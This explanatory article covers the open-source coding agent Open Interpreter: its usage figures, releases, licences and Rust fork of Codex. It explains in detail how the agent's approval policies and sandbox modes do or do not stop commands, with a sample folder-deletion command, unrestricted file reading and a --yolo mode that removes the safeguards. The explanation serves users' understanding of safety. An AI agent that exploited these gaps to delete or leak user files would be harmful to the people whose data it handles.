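Open Interpreter is among the more popular open-source agents on GitHub, where the project publishes its code, but there is much less evidence of regular use. Most of its popularity dates from the Python version. The name now refers to the Rust version, a coding agent with a built-in sandbox and a more detailed permission system.

### Stars, downloads and users

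GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it or show that they like it. Starring takes one click and doesn't require installing the software, so stars measure attention better than use.

The project had 63,970 stars on 15 June 2026, according to GitPedia's *Openinterpreter*, and 68,484 in early October, according to OpenAlternative's *Open Interpreter*. In June, OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, had 77,900 stars and Codex had 92,400, according to Alberts's *Coding agent products (IDEs, CLIs, full suites)*.

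Open Interpreter's star count covers both the earlier Python program and the Rust program that replaced it, because GitHub keeps a project's stars when its owner replaces the code. Most of the stars are from people who starred the Python version. The count rose by about 4,500 between mid-June and early October, after the Rust version had taken over, but OpenAlternative recorded only 53 new stars in the last 30 days of that period. If both figures are right, the new program attracted a burst of interest that soon faded.

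Downloads are a closer measure of use. LFX Insights, a Linux Foundation service that tracks open-source projects, counted 255,047 package downloads over 365 days, or about 700 a day, in records that begin in June 2025. Most were probably of the Python version, because users of the Rust version normally install it with a script from the project's website. People were therefore still downloading the Python package well after its last GitHub release in October 2024. But automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users could be far lower than the number of downloads.

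LFX Insights found only seven other packages that depend on Open Interpreter, although the Python version was also designed to work inside other programs. This suggests that people mostly used it as a finished application, or tried it and stopped using it.

As another sign of use, 225 people had opened issues (bug reports or requests) and 66 had proposed code changes by mid-2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / OpenInterpreter / open-interpreter issue stats*. These are probably undercounts. Ecosyste.ms lists 432 issues and proposals in total, but GitHub numbers both in one sequence, and a proposal included in version 0.4.0 was number 1,493.

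The Rust version has at least one documented use outside the project. Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models and agents, can run it automatically on a set of tasks. Promptfoo's *Open Interpreter* says that the older Python package won't work with this feature.

### The Python releases and the desktop app

On 26 September 2023, a few weeks after version 0.1.0, the project released a complete rewrite of the Python version. It used generators, which are Python functions that return results piece by piece. This made it easier for developers to build Open Interpreter into their own applications.

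The developers tried to make local models more practical in several later releases. One switched local mode to Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, according to NewReleases. Local II, released on 17 October 2023, added support for programs such as LM Studio. Local III followed on 18 June 2024 with a menu for choosing and downloading models, and ready-made settings for several of them. According to G2, Local III's free hosted model was meant to help the project develop an open-source model for controlling computers.

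Open Interpreter added image input in November 2023 and the Computer API in January 2024. Version 0.4.0 added a new screen-control mode that used Anthropic's technology, and the next two releases mostly fixed compatibility problems. The last Python release on GitHub was version 0.4.2, on 24 October 2024, about six weeks after the company announced the 01 Light refunds. The separate Python package reached 0.4.3, according to Safety's *open interpreter*.

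A later copy of the Python version's README, in Open Interpreter's *Feature/UI tars integration*, contains the line "Open Interpreter 1.0 is almost here". The project seems to have used the 1.0 name for the Rust version instead, since the picture at the top of the Rust README comes from a blog post labelled `open-interpreter-1-0`. The Rust version's release numbers restarted at 0.0, though.

The same Python README included an invitation to sign up for early access to a desktop app. Superhuman AI's *Interpreter* reported the app's beta launch around 20 February 2026.

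The app, called Interpreter, was an agent that could fill in PDF forms, edit Excel sheets and write Word documents with tracked changes. Users could run it for free with their own key to a model provider or a ChatGPT account, or pay $20 a month for models that needed no setup. Superhuman AI wrote that it also worked offline, which would require a local model. According to Real Python, by November 2026 the project was offering Interpreter Desktop, an agent for work across apps, files and browser tabs. This was presumably the same product.

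The graphical desktop app took over much of the Python version's original purpose, such as helping people with PDFs and spreadsheets. The program called Open Interpreter is now mainly for software developers.

### Three licences

The project first published the Python version under the MIT licence, which lets companies include the code in closed products. It later switched to AGPL-3.0, which the later Python README and VIPS both list. Companies can still sell services based on the newer Python code, but the AGPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version, or lets people use one over a network, to offer those people its source code under the same licence.

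The Rust version uses Apache-2.0, which again allows closed-source products and also grants users rights to the contributors' patents. The project probably chose it because OpenAI publishes Codex under the same licence. The Python code already released under the AGPL is still subject to that licence's conditions.

### A fork of Codex for cheaper models

By 15 June 2026, the Rust version had replaced the Python code in the project's main repository. Because it is a fork, it gets OpenAI's improvements to Codex only if Open Interpreter's developers add them. Some of the fork's code is still in a folder named `codex-rs`, as a GitCode walkthrough shows.

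OpenAI originally chose Rust. According to heise's *Security and performance*, it moved Codex from the programming language TypeScript to Rust to improve security and speed, and so that users would no longer have to install Node, a separate program that Codex needed.

Open Interpreter's developers describe their fork of Codex as "a coding agent for low-cost models", but they don't explain in the README why they gave up the Python code. Codex already had a sandbox and a permission system, so forking it was probably much less work than adding both to the Python version.

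The motive for focusing on low-cost models is clearer. An agent makes many requests to a model during one task, and providers charge for each token, a short piece of text. In June 2026, Towards AI's *TAI #208* reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek handled 49% of the tokens in coding agents for 4% of the cost, while Anthropic's handled 28% for 70% of the cost, so a token from Anthropic cost about 30 times as much on average as one from DeepSeek. The saving per task may be smaller, since a weaker model can need more attempts.

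This reverses the project's earlier advice. The developers recommended in *Language Models*, from the Python version's documentation, that users start with a hosted model such as GPT-4 because local models were often less capable. The Rust version still works with expensive hosted models, but its developers focus on improving results from low-cost models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. These can also run on a provider's servers, so choosing one doesn't necessarily keep users' data on their own computers.

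### How the program imitates other agents

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and results. Harnesses can present the same job differently. One might require the model to replace a particular passage in a file, while another requires a list of changed lines. A model trained on one format may make mistakes in the other, even when it can work out what the file should contain.

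The Rust version tries to solve this by imitating the harness that suits each model. The user chooses a harness with `/harness`, such as `kimi-cli` for Kimi models or `qwen-code` for Qwen. The `native` option returns to Open Interpreter's own harness. The user selects the model separately with `/model`.

In June 2026 the README listed seven harnesses besides `native`. Promptfoo's later list has fourteen, including imitations of Claude Code and of SWE-agent, an agent for fixing software bugs.

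The idea is plausible, but neither the README nor Real Python's description gives any measurement of the gain. A useful test would run one model on the same tasks under `native` and under an imitation, then compare success rates and costs. Promptfoo would make this fairly easy because it has a setting for the harness. Without such results, users can't tell how much an imitation helps or whether it performs as well as the original agent.

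### Approval policies and sandbox modes

In the Python version, approving a block of code also gives it all of the user's permissions. The Rust version controls approval and permissions separately. Its approval policy determines when the agent asks the user for approval, and its sandbox mode determines what the operating system lets commands do.

Both settings come from Codex. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Security Model*, explains that users can combine any policy with any mode, which gives nine combinations. OpenAI defines them for Codex as follows, and the Rust version uses the same names:

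| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval policy | `untrusted` | Asks before running commands outside a trusted set |
| Approval policy | `on-request` | Asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox |
| Approval policy | `never` | Does not ask |
| Sandbox mode | `read-only` | Can inspect files, but needs approval to edit them or run commands |
| Sandbox mode | `workspace-write` | Can also edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there |
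| Sandbox mode | `danger-full-access` | Has no sandbox limits on files or the network |

Suppose a user starts the Rust version in a folder called `website`, which becomes its workspace. The model then tries to delete a folder somewhere else:

```shell
rm -r ~/Desktop/Archive
```

With `workspace-write` and `on-request`, the agent has to ask the user before running the command, because it would change files outside the workspace. If the user agrees, the command deletes the folder, as it would in the Python version.

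With `workspace-write` and `never`, the user isn't asked for approval. The operating system blocks the deletion, and the model receives an error. In the Python version, turning off approval with `auto_run` would let the same command delete the folder.

The sandbox protects files inside the workspace much less. If the workspace is a folder of photographs, a sorting script could overwrite pictures that have the same name. Because it changes only files in that folder, it can run under `workspace-write` and `on-request` without asking for approval. The Python version would at least have shown the script first. The `untrusted` policy probably would too, since a newly written script is unlikely to be in the trusted set, but it also brings back the frequent prompts that people learn to approve without reading.

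Private files are also at risk. The `workspace-write` mode restricts where the agent can edit, but OpenAI's definition sets no similar limit on reading. Codex turns network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which makes it harder for a command to upload a stolen file. But if the model is hosted, its provider receives anything the command prints.

Users can add their own checks with hooks, which are scripts that run at set points, such as just before a command. A hook can block a command that breaks a project's rules. The user must review a hook before it first runs and again whenever it changes. The developers warn that hooks do not replace the sandbox or approvals, according to GitCode.

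The `--yolo` option removes both the prompts and the sandbox, and Real Python recommends it only for throwaway environments. Promptfoo warns that the sandbox itself "is not a security boundary for hostile models" and advises testers to use a disposable workspace or an external sandbox when they loosen the restrictions. The CIBER attack tests were run on an agent without these protections, so they don't show how well the new design works.

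### The two programs in late 2026

Developers were still working on the Rust version in early October, when OpenAlternative listed version 0.0.55 and a code change made eight hours earlier. Terminal Trove's *Nanocoder vs. Open Interpreter* describes it as active, with support for more than 100 model providers.

The Rust README directs people who want the Python version to a community-maintained copy under the GitHub username endolith. The project had therefore handed over the original program by June 2026, but the README doesn't show how often endolith updates it or fixes security problems.

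Old instructions still lead people to the Python version. ToolJunction's *About Open Interpreter* and VIPS both give the install command as `pip install open-interpreter`, and an example from VIPS uses Claude Opus 4.7, a model much newer than the package's 2024 releases. Both versions start with the command `interpreter`, so someone who reads about the Rust version's sandbox but follows one of these guides could end up running the Python version without a sandbox.
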